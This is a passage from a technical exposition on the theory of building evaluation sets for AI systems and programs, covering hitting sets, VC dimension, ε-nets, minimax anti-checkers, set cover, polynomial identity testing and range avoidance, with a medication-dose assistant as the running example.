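is enough for all $m$ estimates. The proof is short and also serves as a procedure. The evaluator draws items $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ from the best $q$ and records a loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1 for each. For environment $i$ it multiplies each loss by $p_i(Z)/q(Z)$. The weighted losses have the right mean, as in any importance sampling. Since $\ell$ never exceeds 1, their variance is at most $\mathbb{E}_q[(p_i/q)^2] = 1 + \chi^2(p_i\|q)$, which is at most $1+V$.

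A small variance alone doesn't give a good high-probability guarantee for a plain average, because a few rare items with huge weights can push the average far from the truth. The evaluator therefore splits the items into equal blocks, averages the weighted losses within each block, and takes the median of the block averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of a block of $8(1+V)/\varepsilon^2$ items is more than ε from the truth with probability at most 1/8. The median can be that far off only if at least half the block averages are, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of blocks. If the number of blocks is a large enough multiple of $\log(m/\delta)$, this probability is below $\delta/m$ for each environment, so the probability of an error in any of the $m$ environments is at most δ.

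The theorem describes how the number of items needed grows, and a builder should check the constants before relying on it. With 20 environments, a margin of five percentage points, δ = 5%, and a proposal that keeps every weight at or below 2, a standard bound for averages (Hoeffding's inequality) gives 1,337 items per environment for separate testing, or 26,740 in all. The median procedure, with the block size from the proof, needs nine blocks of 6,400 items, or 57,600 in all, which is more than separate testing needs. But when the weights have a known small maximum, the evaluator can use the plain weighted average instead of the median. In this example, it meets the same specification with 5,348 shared items, a fifth as many as separate testing.

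Wu and colleagues also show that the theorem is close to the best possible. Any procedure that draws items independently from a fixed $q$ needs on the order of $V/\varepsilon^2$ items, as long as no single weight is extremely large. They need that condition because an environment can have an enormous χ² divergence from $q$ even when the two differ only on a tiny set of questions, too rare to change the environment's failure rate by more than a fraction of ε. Whether the lower bound holds without the condition is an open problem. The logarithm of $m$ is also unavoidable in general, even when $V$ is at most 1 and the evaluator chooses each item after seeing the earlier answers.

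The result extends to an infinite range of environments, such as every possible mixture of hospital and pharmacy questions. The evaluator chooses a finite list of environments so that every environment in the range is within total variation distance ε/2 of one on the list, then runs the procedure on that list with a margin of ε/2.

To compute the weights, the evaluator must know how likely each question is in each environment. Nobody knows this for free-form text, but for the dose assistant, the service can estimate how often each site's questions fall into each combination of the ten factors and use the ratios of those frequencies as weights. This assumes that hospital and pharmacy questions within the same combination are alike. If pharmacists abbreviate drug names and hospital doctors don't, and the assistant misreads the abbreviations, the estimates for both will be wrong no matter how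 many items the service draws.

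## One fixed set that catches every bad model in a class

A random draw of 299 dose questions will probably catch any one assistant with a failure rate of 1%, but it probably won't catch every assistant in a large group of them. Suppose the developers have 1,000 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and each has a failure rate of exactly 1%. On average, about 50 will pass all 299 questions. If the developers release a checkpoint with a perfect score, it will be one of those 50. To prevent this, the health service needs a hitting set, which is a set of questions that includes at least one that each bad checkpoint fails.

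### A positive probability proves existence

In the toy class of 40 bad assistants, one for each value of each factor, a random draw of 11 items has about a 16% chance of catching all 40. A random draw is therefore a poor way to obtain a hitting set of that size, but the 16% chance proves that one exists, because the chance would be zero if no set of 11 items caught all 40 assistants. This argument is an example of the probabilistic method, which proves that an object with some property exists by showing that a random object has the property with probability above zero.

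For most classes nobody can calculate the exact probability. The union bound is a cheap substitute. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. In the toy class, each assistant escapes $n$ random items with probability $0.75^n$, so the probability that any of them escapes is at most $40 \times 0.75^n$. This falls below 1 at $n = 13$, so a hitting set of 13 items exists. At $n = 11$ the sum is about 1.7, which tells us nothing, even though the draw succeeds 16% of the time and four well-chosen items are enough. The union bound loses this much because it adds up the escapes as if no two ever happened in the same draw. (The same method shows that short lists containing every pair of factor values exist.)

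### Counting the systems

Let $H$ be a finite class of deterministic systems, so that each item either exposes a given system or doesn't. Fixing a randomized system's seed makes the system deterministic, and each seed counts as a separate member of $H$.

A system with a failure rate of at least ε passes $n$ independent items with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. There are at most $|H|$ such systems, so by the union bound

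$$\Pr(\text{some bad system in } H \text{ passes all } n \text{ items}) \le |H|\,e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

The right-hand side is at most δ whenever

$$n \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

A draw of this size is a hitting set for all of $H$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. A hitting set exists whenever the right-hand side is below 1, which requires $n > \ln|H|/\varepsilon$. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give the same proof for machine learning in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. A learned rule that fits every training example but is often wrong poses the same problem as a model that passes every test but often fails.

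With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, a class of one system has $\ln|H| = 0$, and the formula gives 300 items, one more than the exact calculation. For the 1,000 checkpoints it gives 991. Each further tenfold increase in the class adds only about 230 items, because the number of items grows with the logarithm of the class size. The guarantee holds even if the checkpoints don't fail independently. Neighbouring checkpoints probably share many faults, in which case fewer items would be enough, but the union bound doesn't account for this overlap. Once the draw has succeeded, the developers can look at the results and pick any of the 1,000 checkpoints. If they train one further, the guarantee doesn't cover the result, because it is a new system outside the class.

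Now let $H$ contain every possible setting of a network with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each. There are $2^{128{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ settings, so $\ln|H|$ is about 89 billion. The formula then gives about 9 trillion items, or roughly 69 for every bit in the model.

The figure of 9 trillion items is an upper bound, so a smaller set may be enough. The count behind it is crude. It includes all the settings that produce gibberish, which almost any item would catch. It also counts networks separately when they differ only in the order of their internal units, although they give the same answers.

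A small set is also not guaranteed to be enough. Suppose there are a billion questions such that, for every subset of them, some setting of the network fails that subset and answers the rest correctly. If $D$ is uniform over those questions, a hitting set must contain more than 990 million of them. Otherwise the omitted questions make up at least 1% of the total, and some setting fails exactly those. A real 8-billion-parameter network may not be flexible enough for this, but the example shows that a class this large need not have a small hitting set.

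The figure does show that some finite set works for the whole class, no matter how large the task family is. The set would work even if a supplier had trained a network on it, because the trained network is just another setting of the same parameters. If that network passed every item, its failure rate under $D$ would still be below 1%.

In practice, the best way to use the formula is to make the class smaller. If the model is fixed and hospitals can change only twenty on/off options, there are about a million configurations, and 1,686 random items are enough to catch every bad one with 95% confidence. The health service can then let each hospital choose its own options without testing every configuration separately.

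*Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to software testing, to decide when further random tests of a program are unlikely to reach new code. Each rule in the class labels every block of code as always, never or sometimes run, so a program with 16 blocks has $3^{16}$ possible rules. Setting ε and δ both to 10% gives 199 tests. The paper's example program classifies triangles, and one branch handles equilateral triangles, which make up about 1% of the random inputs. The tests happened to reach that branch, but a random set of 199 would miss it 13.5% of the time. The bound doesn't guarantee reaching it, because 1% is well below ε. The guarantee also covers only which code runs, so the program could run every block and still give wrong answers.

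### Failure regions with a simple shape

Counting doesn't work for infinite classes, even when the faults are simple. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong dose to every patient above some unknown weight. There are infinitely many such assistants, one for each possible threshold, but a single question about a patient in the heaviest 1% catches every one that fails on at least 1% of patients. If the assistant instead fails within some range of weights, 99 questions are enough, one at each percentile, because any range that contains more than 1% of patients must include a percentile.

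The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this kind of simplicity. A system's failure region is the set of items it fails. A class shatters a group of $k$ items if, for each of the group's $2^k$ subsets, some system in the class fails exactly that subset. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest group the class shatters. It is 1 for weight thresholds. It is 2 for ranges of weights, because no range contains the lightest and heaviest of three patients without the one in between. Shattering $d$ items takes at least $2^d$ different systems, so $d$ is at most $\log_2|H|$.

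Geometers call a set of points an ε-net if it contains at least one point from every region of probability at least ε, so a hitting set is an ε-net for the failure regions. Haussler and Welzl introduced the term and proved that a class of VC dimension $d$ has an ε-net whose size depends only on $d$ and ε, however many points there are to choose from.

The proof counts patterns of failure instead of systems. Draw $n$ items and imagine drawing another $n$. If a bad system passes the whole first half, it will probably fail at least $\varepsilon n/2$ items in the second half. Now keep the same $2n$ items but shuffle them between the halves. For any one pattern with that many failures, the chance that they all land in the second half is at most $2^{-\varepsilon n/2}$. A class of VC dimension $d$ can produce at most $(2en/d)^d$ different patterns on $2n$ items (here $e$ is 2.718…), even if it contains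 infinitely many systems. The union bound over the patterns then gives

$$\Pr(\text{some bad system passes}) \le 2\left(\frac{2en}{d}\right)^{d} 2^{-\varepsilon n/2}.$$

As $n$ grows, the exponential term eventually wins. Blumer and colleagues show that the right-hand side is at most δ when

$$n \ge \max\left(\frac{4}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{2}{\delta},\ \frac{8d}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{13}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

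Suppose the dose assistant fails when the patient's weight is in one unknown range and their kidney function is in another. Its failure region is a rectangle, and the class of rectangles has VC dimension 4. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 33,000 items. *Almost Tight Bounds for ε-Nets* (Komlós, Pach and Woeginger, 1992) proves a sharper inequality that reduces this to about 4,600. But if the records allow only 1,000 different values for each measurement, there are about 250 billion rectangles, and the counting formula gives 2,925 items, so using the VC dimension doesn't always give the smaller set when the class is finite.

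Using the VC dimension helps more when the class is very large relative to that dimension. Suppose the assistant fails whenever a weighted sum of 1,000 yes/no features exceeds some limit. There are at least $2^{499{,}500}$ such rules, so the counting formula gives at least 35 million items. The VC dimension is at most 1,001, so Blumer and colleagues' formula gives about 8.3 million.

Choosing the items deliberately can do much better than drawing them at random. If failures depend on two measurements and always lie on one side of a straight line, Komlós and colleagues prove that 199 well-chosen items catch every system with a failure rate above 1%, fewer than the 299 random items needed for a single system. But they also show that for every $d \ge 2$, some classes have no ε-net much smaller than a constant times $(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$, however we choose the points.

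All of this depends on the linking assumption that the systems' failure regions are simple, which seems doubtful for language models. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude, which suggests that a model's failures don't fill simple ranges of a few measurable factors.

### What program testing adds

With a conventional program, the tester can derive the VC dimension from the code's structure instead of assuming it. Romanik and Vitter do this for several kinds of short program in *Using Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension to Analyze the Testing Complexity of Program Segments*. They begin with exact testing. If a program is known to compute a polynomial of degree at most $n$, then $n+1$ test points are enough to identify the polynomial. But a single if-then-else statement can make exact testing impossible. Suppose the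 correct program always outputs $x+2$, and $m$ is the largest input in the tester's finite set. A faulty program can output $x+2$ up to $m$ and $x-2$ beyond it, and still pass every test.

They therefore look for a weaker guarantee, that with high probability over random tests, every program in the class that passes has a small average error. To bound the number of tests, they use a version of the VC dimension based on whether outputs are positive. For $n$ lines of code that only add, subtract and multiply, this dimension is at least $n+1$ and at most on the order of $n^2\log n$. An if-then-else statement roughly doubles the dimension of the code in its branches. Long programs with many if-then-else statements in sequence have a higher dimension than programs with the same number nested inside one another, although people may find the nested version harder to read.

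For a class of dimension 4 in which no single error exceeds 1, Romanik and Vitter's theorem requires about a million random tests to show with 95% confidence that the average error is below 1%. They say that they aren't recommending random testing, and that they use the bound to compare how hard different program structures are to test.

One of their results shows that a short program isn't necessarily simple. If the code may also round down and raise numbers to powers, eight lines are enough for an infinite dimension. The program stores a fraction and, on input $x$, outputs the fraction's $x$-th binary digit. By choosing the digits, someone can make the program output 1 on any set of inputs. This works in so few lines because the stored number can contain an arbitrarily long list of exceptions.

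Limiting the precision of stored numbers removes this problem, which is why the crude count for the 8-billion-parameter network is finite. It also caps the network's VC dimension at 128 billion. Romanik and Vitter use a theorem by Goldberg and Jerrum that applies when the parameters can be any real numbers and the program only does arithmetic and comparisons. The theorem bounds the VC dimension by a constant times the number of parameters times the running time. For a network that uses each of its 8 billion parameters at least once, that product is over $10^{19}$, far higher than the cap from counting bits.

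Tests don't have to be random in this theory. *Approximate Testing and Learnability* (Romanik, 1992) studies finite sets that separate a correct concept from every concept that differs from it by more than a fixed error bound. Romanik defines a "testing dimension" and uses it to prove that some classes are untestable in this sense.

### A game between an evaluator and an opponent

A hitting set guarantees only that each bad system fails at least one item, so a score of 990 out of 991 may come from a terrible system or a fairly good one. An anti-checker set gives a stronger guarantee, since every system in the class fails at least a fixed share of its items. In *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, Lipton and Young use an imagined game to prove when small anti-checker sets exist.

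The evaluator picks an item and the opponent picks a system from $H$, each without seeing the other's choice. The evaluator scores 1 if the system fails the item and 0 if it passes. Both may choose at random. A random choice by the opponent is a mixture of systems, like a service that picks a model at random to answer each question.

Suppose no mixture does well on every item. More exactly, suppose that for every mixture there is some item that it fails with probability at least $v$. The item may differ from one mixture to the next. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there must then be a single distribution $q^*$ over items under which every system in $H$ has a failure rate of at least $v$. The largest $v$ for which this works is the value of the game,

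$$V = \min_{p}\max_{x}\Pr_{f\sim p}(f \text{ fails } x) = \max_{q}\min_{f}\Pr_{x\sim q}(f \text{ fails } x),$$

where $p$ ranges over mixtures of systems and $q$ over distributions of items.

In the toy class, an equal mixture of the 40 assistants fails each item with probability 25%, because each item contains 10 of the 40 values. The evaluator can guarantee the same rate by drawing combinations uniformly, so $V$ is 25%. If the class also includes a perfect assistant, $V$ falls to zero, because the opponent will always pick that assistant and it fails no item.

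The distribution $q^*$ may spread over an enormous number of items, so the next step is to replace it with a short list. Draw $k$ items independently from $q^*$, and let γ be the amount of difficulty the evaluator is willing to give up. (Lipton and Young call it ε, which here already means a failure rate.) For any one system, Hoeffding's inequality says that the share of failed items drops below $V-\gamma$ with probability at most $e^{-2k\gamma^2}$. By the union bound, the chance that this happens for any system in $H$ is at most $|H|e^{-2k\gamma^2}$, which is below 1 when

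$$k > \frac{\ln|H|}{2\gamma^2}.$$

So there is a list of $k$ items, possibly with repeats, on which every system fails at least a fraction $V-\gamma$ of the items. A list of 346 items is enough for 1,000 systems and $\gamma = 0.1$. If $V$ is 40%, every system fails at least 30% of that list. The 346-item figure only guarantees that such a list exists, whereas drawing 496 items at random produces one at least 95% of the time.

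As with hitting sets, the bound can be far above the true minimum. In the toy class, every assistant fails exactly one of the four items in the hitting set. That failure rate matches $V$ with no slack, while the formula requires 738 items even with a slack of five percentage points.

The choice of distribution strongly affects the size of the hitting set that the proof guarantees. Suppose all 1,000 checkpoints fail 1% of ordinary questions, but the game's value $V$ is one half. Each checkpoint passes ten items drawn from $q^*$ with probability at most $1/1{,}024$, so some set of ten items catches all 1,000. With ordinary questions, the same proof needs nearly 700 items. But finding $q^*$ can require knowing in advance which systems fail which items.

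### Anti-checkers for every small circuit

Lipton and Young's main application requires no assumption about mixtures, because the condition follows from the difficulty of the task. The systems are Boolean circuits, networks of logic gates that take $b$ bits and answer yes or no. A circuit's size is the number of bits needed to describe it. For a yes/no task $L$, let $C_L(b)$ be the size of the smallest circuit that answers correctly on all $2^b$ inputs.

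Their theorem is that, for every sufficiently large $b$, every γ > 0 and every size

$$s \le \frac{C_L(b)\,\gamma^2}{3b},$$

there is a list of $s/\gamma^2$ inputs on which every circuit of size $s$ gives the wrong answer to at least a share $1/2-\gamma$. One half is the most anyone could hope for. One circuit always answers yes and another always answers no, and one of them must be right on at least half of any list.

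The proof uses the sampling argument on both sides of the game. If $V = 1/2 - a$, the opponent has a mixture of small circuits that is wrong with probability at most $1/2-a$ on every input. Sampling about $b\ln 2/(2a^2)$ circuits from that mixture gives a group whose majority vote is right on all $2^b$ inputs. Combining these circuits gives one circuit of size roughly $bs\ln 2/(2a^2)$ that solves the whole task. By definition, its size can't be smaller than $C_L(b)$, which is at least $3bs/\gamma^2$. So $a$ is at most about $0.34\gamma$, and $V$ is very close to one half.

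That leaves about 0.66γ of slack for sampling the inputs. There are at most $2^s$ circuits of size $s$, so $\ln|H|$ is at most $s\ln 2$. The formula for $k$ then gives about $0.8s/\gamma^2$ inputs, which is within the promised number. For example, if γ = 1/3 and $s$ is at most $C_L(b)/27b$, there is a single list of $9s$ inputs such that every circuit of size $s$ is wrong on at least a sixth of them.

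Lipton and Young call this surprising, because getting part of a fixed list right seems much easier than getting all $2^b$ inputs right. The limit on size is essential because, for any such list, a circuit larger than $s$ by a factor on the order of $b$ can store all the answers.

*Beyond Natural Proofs* (2019) uses a different construction, which builds the set one input at a time. Each new input rules out a share of the circuits that have been right so far, until none are left. *Quantum Meets the Minimum Circuit Size Problem* (2021) extends this to quantum circuits. Both papers guarantee only that each circuit fails on at least one input. The list in Lipton and Young's theorem depends on γ, but *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (2020) proves that a single distribution can be hard at every error level, with the accuracy of smaller circuits held closer to chance.

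The best-known case is the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The hypothesis is that no family of circuits of size polynomial in $b$ solves SAT. This is widely believed but unproven, and it is stronger than P ≠ NP. If it holds, then for any polynomial size limit $s$ and any fixed γ, there are infinitely many input lengths at which a single list of $s/\gamma^2$ formulas is hard for every circuit within the limit, meaning that each circuit is wrong on at least a share $1/2-\gamma$ of the list. If it is false, some family of polynomial-size circuits answers every formula correctly, so no list can be hard for those circuits.

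The theorem doesn't identify any of the formulas. *Localizability of the approximation method* (2022) notes the lack of a polynomial-time algorithm that outputs such a list for an arbitrary function. For SAT, an efficient generator is known only under further unproven assumptions, including the existence of sufficiently secure one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

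## From a proof that a set exists to a set that can be run

For every version of the dose assistant, there is a perfect evaluation set with only one item. If the version is faulty, it fails some question, and that question is enough to expose it. If it is never wrong, any question will do, because it passes them all. The argument is valid, but a builder can't use it to choose the question without already knowing whether the assistant is faulty and, if so, which question it fails.

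Software testers met this problem in the 1970s. In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors in a program. To use the theorem, a tester must show that a given test is reliable. *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* (Howden, 1976) calls a set of test data reliable if it reveals an error whenever the program contains one. Every program has a reliable set, by the one-item argument, but Howden proved that no effective procedure produces one for all programs.

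*Solving Problems with Finite Test Sets* (Calude, Jurgensen and Legg, 2000) extends the one-item argument to every statement of first-order arithmetic. An example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, checking the even numbers up to the first counterexample gives the right verdict. If it is true, checking a single number is enough. A finite test set therefore exists either way, though Calude and colleagues call their existence proof "computationally meaningless." No program can compute how far to check for every statement of this kind. Such a program would give a limit for the statement "program X is still running after $n$ steps, for every $n$." Running X up to that limit would then show whether it ever stops, which Turing proved that no general procedure can determine.

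A narrow model class can make the one-item set easy to find. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) studies short LISP programs that only take a data structure apart and reassemble the pieces, with no branches or loops. It proves that one input whose elements are all different separates any well-formed program of this kind from all the others, provided the programs are defined on it. It also shows that, for most programming languages, no automatic method can always produce data that separate a program from every alternative that behaves differently. Running two programs on such data would decide whether they are equivalent, and that question is undecidable in those languages.

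### Drawing, checking and redrawing

The simplest practical method is to draw the items at random and accept the error probability δ. For example, 991 randomly drawn questions catch all 1,000 checkpoints with 95% probability. In the other 5% of draws, the set misses at least one checkpoint and the builder gets no warning.

When the property is quick to check, the builder can discard a bad draw and try again. The set that passes the check has the property for certain, so δ is zero, and luck affects only how long the builder waits. If each draw succeeds with probability $p$, the average number of draws is $1/p$. In the toy class of 40 bad assistants, a draw of 11 items contains all 40 factor values about 16% of the time, so the builder needs about six draws on average. A draw of eight items succeeds about once in 114 tries, which a computer can make instantly, but a draw of four succeeds only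 about once in 19 billion. The direct rule (first values together, then second values, and so on) gives those four items without searching.

If the class instead contains every setting of a large network, the checker must prove that no bad setting passes all the items, and nobody knows how to do that in feasible time.

### Choosing items from a table of known failures

A builder with a catalogue of faulty systems can run them all on a pool of candidate items and use the results to choose items. The table shows six faulty assistants and four questions.

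| Question about | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | A6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops for an infant | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| An hourly infusion | passes | passes | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Impaired kidneys | fails | fails | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| A dose, asked in Spanish | passes | fails | passes | passes | passes | fails |

Finding the smallest set of questions that catches all six assistants is a set cover problem. The greedy method repeatedly adds the question that catches the most assistants not yet caught. It starts with the kidney question, which catches four assistants and leaves A3 and A6. No single question catches both, so the method needs two more questions and ends with three. The smallest set has only two, the infant question and the infusion question.

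The greedy method can't do much worse than this. Suppose the best set has $m$ items and the catalogue has $N$ systems. At every stage, the items in the best set together catch all the remaining systems, so at least one of them catches at least $1/m$ of those systems. After $t$ choices, at most $N(1-1/m)^t$ systems remain. Once $t$ exceeds $m\ln N$, this bound is below 1, so no systems remain. With 1,000 systems and a best set of 10 items, the bound first falls below 1 at $t = 66$, so the greedy method needs at most 66 items. Chvátal proved a sharper bound in 1979, which also applies when items have different costs. The greedy set costs at most $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$ times the minimum, where $k$ is the largest number of systems that any one item catches. For the table, $k = 4$ and the factor is about 2.08.

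Dinur and Steurer showed in 2014 that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor noticeably better than $\ln N$ unless P = NP. (P is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to check. Most researchers believe that the two differ.)

The greedy method also turns the random argument for the 1,000 checkpoints into an explicit construction. If each checkpoint fails at least 1% of the pool, then at every stage some question catches at least 1% of the checkpoints that remain, so 688 questions are enough to catch them all. This is fewer than the 991 random questions, and the result is certain if the checkpoints are deterministic. However, the method needs a table of every checkpoint's result on every question. For a pool of 10,000 questions, someone has to collect and score ten million answers.

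The guarantee covers only the systems in the catalogue, which the builder already knew were bad. The set is useful for retesting them with little effort after a repair, but its value for a new system depends on whether that system's faults resemble the old ones. A builder can estimate how well the set catches new bad systems if more are available from the same source. If the finished set catches every system in a random sample of 59 bad systems that were not used to choose its items, then with 95% confidence it catches at least 95% of the bad systems from that source. This result does not extend to a supplier who uses a different training method, because that supplier is a different source.

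Budd and colleagues prove one case in which a short catalogue covers a much larger class. Their programs are decision tables, in which each rule states which conditions must be true, which must be false and which don't matter, and lists the actions to take. The catalogue consists of copies of the program, each with one "doesn't matter" changed to "true" or "false." If a set of tests exercises every rule and exposes every copy that behaves differently from the original, it also exposes every other consistent table with the same conditions and actions that behaves differently. This requires that no two rules prescribe the same set of actions. The result can fail without that requirement. Budd and colleagues give two tables with four conditions each that agree on eight inputs, enough to expose every copy in the catalogue for one of them, but differ on a ninth. A language model has no table of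 rules like this, so the proof doesn't extend to it.

If the class is finite but too large to tabulate, the builder can generate its members as needed. Bergadano and Gunetti, in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (1996), start with an empty test set and use a learning algorithm to find an alternative program that agrees with the tested program on every item so far. They then look for an input on which the two differ, add it to the set, and repeat until no alternative remains. The finished set distinguishes the program from every alternative in the class that isn't equivalent to it. This guarantee requires the procedure to decide whether two programs are equivalent, but their implementation replaces that decision with a search that stops after a time limit.

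The evaluation set needn't be large. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that, for a finite class of programs, the expected number of test points is at most the logarithm of the number of programs.

Set cover also applies to telling good systems apart. Das and Gupta (2026), in *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing*, consider an evaluator who talks to one of several known language models and wants to identify it. They prove that choosing the lowest-cost collection of tests that separates every pair of models is exactly a set cover problem with costs. The items to cover are the pairs of models (45 pairs for ten models), and each test covers the pairs whose answers it makes distinguishable.

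The evaluator has to estimate the models' true pass rates. No finite sample is enough to tell whether a difference in pass rate is just above or just below a threshold, so Das and Gupta use two thresholds. Suppose these are 20 and 30 percentage points. With 95% confidence, every pair of models that the chosen collection separates then differs by at least 20 points on some prompt. If the evaluator uses the greedy method, the collection's cost is also within that method's usual factor of the lowest cost of separating every pair by 30 points. For 100 candidate prompts, their formula requires 5,395 answers from each model to each prompt, or about 5.4 million in total. Identifying the unknown model with 95% confidence then takes at most 2,340 more answers. These are worst-case figures from a paper without experiments, so real models may need far fewer. The method also assumes that the unknown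 model is one of the ten, so it would misidentify any other model as one of them.

### Polynomial identity testing

In one well-studied problem, random items work extremely well, but nobody knows how to replace them with a short explicit list. Suppose a hospital rewrites the formula that computes a dose from 100 measurements. Both versions are polynomials of degree at most 10, meaning no term multiplies more than ten measurements together, counting repeats. The hospital wants to know whether the two versions always agree, that is, whether their difference is zero everywhere.

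The Schwartz-Zippel lemma states that a nonzero polynomial $p$ of degree at most $d$ is rarely zero at a random point. If each coordinate comes independently and uniformly from a set $S$ of numbers, then

$$\Pr(p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 0) \le \frac{d}{|S|}.$$

With one variable, this holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ roots. For more variables, write $p$ in powers of $x_1$, and let $k$ be the highest power that appears. The coefficient of $x_1^k$ is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most $d-k$ in the other variables, so by induction it is zero with probability at most $(d-k)/|S|$. If it isn't zero, $p$ becomes a polynomial of degree $k$ in $x_1$ alone, which is zero with probability at most $k/|S|$. The two bounds add up to $d/|S|$.

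With degree 10 and 1,000 possible values per coordinate, a wrong formula agrees with the right one on at most 1% of points. Testing three points chosen independently at random reduces the chance of missing the error to at most one in a million. The linking assumption here is an algebraic theorem that every wrong formula in the class fails at least 99% of the items.

Now suppose the hospital wants one fixed list of points for all future rewrites and makes no further assumption about the formulas. It can use every point whose coordinates are non-negative whole numbers with a sum of at most 10. This list is explicit and catches every nonzero polynomial of degree at most 10, but it has about 47 trillion points. No shorter list would work, because a polynomial of this kind has as many possible terms as the list has points. With fewer points than terms, some choice of coefficients would make the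 polynomial zero at every point on the list but not everywhere.

A much shorter list exists if the formulas are short. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits can compute the difference between the two versions. There are at most $2^{10{,}000}$ such programs, and each one that computes a nonzero polynomial gives zero at all $k$ random points with probability at most $100^{-k}$. By the union bound, there is a list of 1,506 points on which none of these polynomials is zero everywhere. With 1,510 points, a random list fails with probability less than one in a billion. In 1980, Heintz and Schnorr proved a more general result for formulas that can contain arbitrary constants. This class is infinite, so counting programs is no longer enough, but a universal list still exists. Its length is polynomial in the number of variables and the number of operations in the formula, and nearly all lists of that length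 work.

No one knows an efficient deterministic procedure that produces these lists for general formulas, because such a procedure would also solve a famous open problem. A polynomial built from any 1,507 terms of degree at most 10 has 1,507 unknown coefficients. Requiring it to be zero at each of the 1,506 points on a universal list gives 1,506 linear equations, which always have a nonzero solution that a computer can find quickly. Every nonzero polynomial that a 10,000-bit program can compute is nonzero at some point on the list, so no such program can compute this one.

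A procedure that built universal lists for every program size would therefore produce specific polynomials that are provably hard to compute. Complexity theorists have tried for decades to prove that even one specific polynomial is that hard. Kabanets and Impagliazzo proved in 2003 that even if the tester can read the formulas, an efficient deterministic test would imply a major lower bound on the size of Boolean or arithmetic circuits.

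This gap matters less to a builder than it may seem, because four extra points reduce δ from about 2% to less than one in a billion. But there is no proof that this particular random list works, so anyone who receives it has to trust that its author drew it at random and didn't choose points that a favoured formula passes.

### Range avoidance

Korten (2021), in *The Hardest Explicit Construction*, observes that most probabilistic existence proofs can be rewritten as compression arguments, in which every object without the desired property has an unusually short description.

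The hitting set for checkpoints is an example. Suppose there are 1,024 checkpoints, each of which fails at least 1% of the possible questions. If a set of 759 questions is not a hitting set, some checkpoint passes all of them. The set can then be described by naming that checkpoint, which takes ten bits, and giving each question's position among the questions that the checkpoint passes. These are at most 99% of all questions, so a position takes about 0.0145 fewer bits than the question itself. Encoding all 759 positions together saves 11 bits, which makes the whole description at least one bit shorter than the normal one. There are only half as many of these shorter descriptions as there are sets, so at least half of all sets are hitting sets.

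The range avoidance problem is to find an object without a short description. The input is a Boolean circuit $C$ that turns $n$ bits into $m$ bits, where $m > n$, and the task is to find an $m$-bit string that $C$ never outputs. Such a string must exist, because $2^n$ inputs can't produce all $2^m$ strings. For the checkpoints, $C$ would be the program that turns short descriptions back into question sets. (It has to run efficiently, which is easy if the questions are in a list but may not be if they are free text and the program has to find, say, the trillionth question that a checkpoint passes.)

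Korten notes that a random string solves range avoidance with probability at least one half. One call to an NP oracle, an imaginary device that instantly solves any problem in NP, can check whether it does. Drawing random strings until one passes this check therefore solves range avoidance if the oracle is available. The open question is how to do it without randomness.

Ren, Santhanam and Wang (2022), in *On the Range Avoidance Problem for Circuits*, use truth tables to illustrate the problem. In the dose example, a rule that marks each of the 1,048,576 combinations as safe or unsafe has a truth table of 1,048,576 bits. A circuit with 1,024 gates takes fewer than 27,000 bits to describe, so a program that turns circuit descriptions into truth tables has a far shorter input than output. Any string the program never outputs is the truth table of a rule that no circuit of that size can compute.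 Shannon showed that most rules need larger circuits, but proving this for a specific rule is very hard.

Korten proves that finding such hard truth tables is, in one sense, the hardest problem of this type. A deterministic polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can solve range avoidance in general if and only if one can construct hard truth tables. The proof builds on work by Jeřábek and goes as follows when $C$ turns $n$ bits into $2n$:

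1. Apply $C$ to an $n$-bit string, split the output into two halves, apply $C$ to each half, and continue until the pieces form a long string. Computing any one bit of this string requires following only one branch of the tree, so every string made in this way has a small circuit.
2. Take a truth table with no small circuit. It can't have come from the tree.
3. Put the table at the bottom of the tree and work upwards. For each pair of neighbouring pieces, use the oracle to look for an input from which $C$ produces the pair. If there is one, put it one level up and continue.
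4. If this succeeded all the way to the top, the table would have come from the tree after all. It must therefore get stuck at some pair, and that pair is a string that $C$ never outputs.

In 2024, Chen, Hirahara and Ren, and separately Li, found algorithms that always output the same solution for a given circuit. This was surprising because at least half of all strings are solutions and none looks special. Korten and Pitassi (2024), in *Strong vs. Weak Range Avoidance and the Linear Ordering Principle*, then reduced range avoidance to a simpler problem. Given a circuit that compares pairs of $n$-bit strings and supposedly orders them all, the task is to find the smallest string or show that the order is inconsistent. As of April 2024, this was the best upper bound on the difficulty of range avoidance. The reduction doesn't give a builder a usable algorithm, because nobody knows how to find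 the smallest of $2^n$ strings efficiently.

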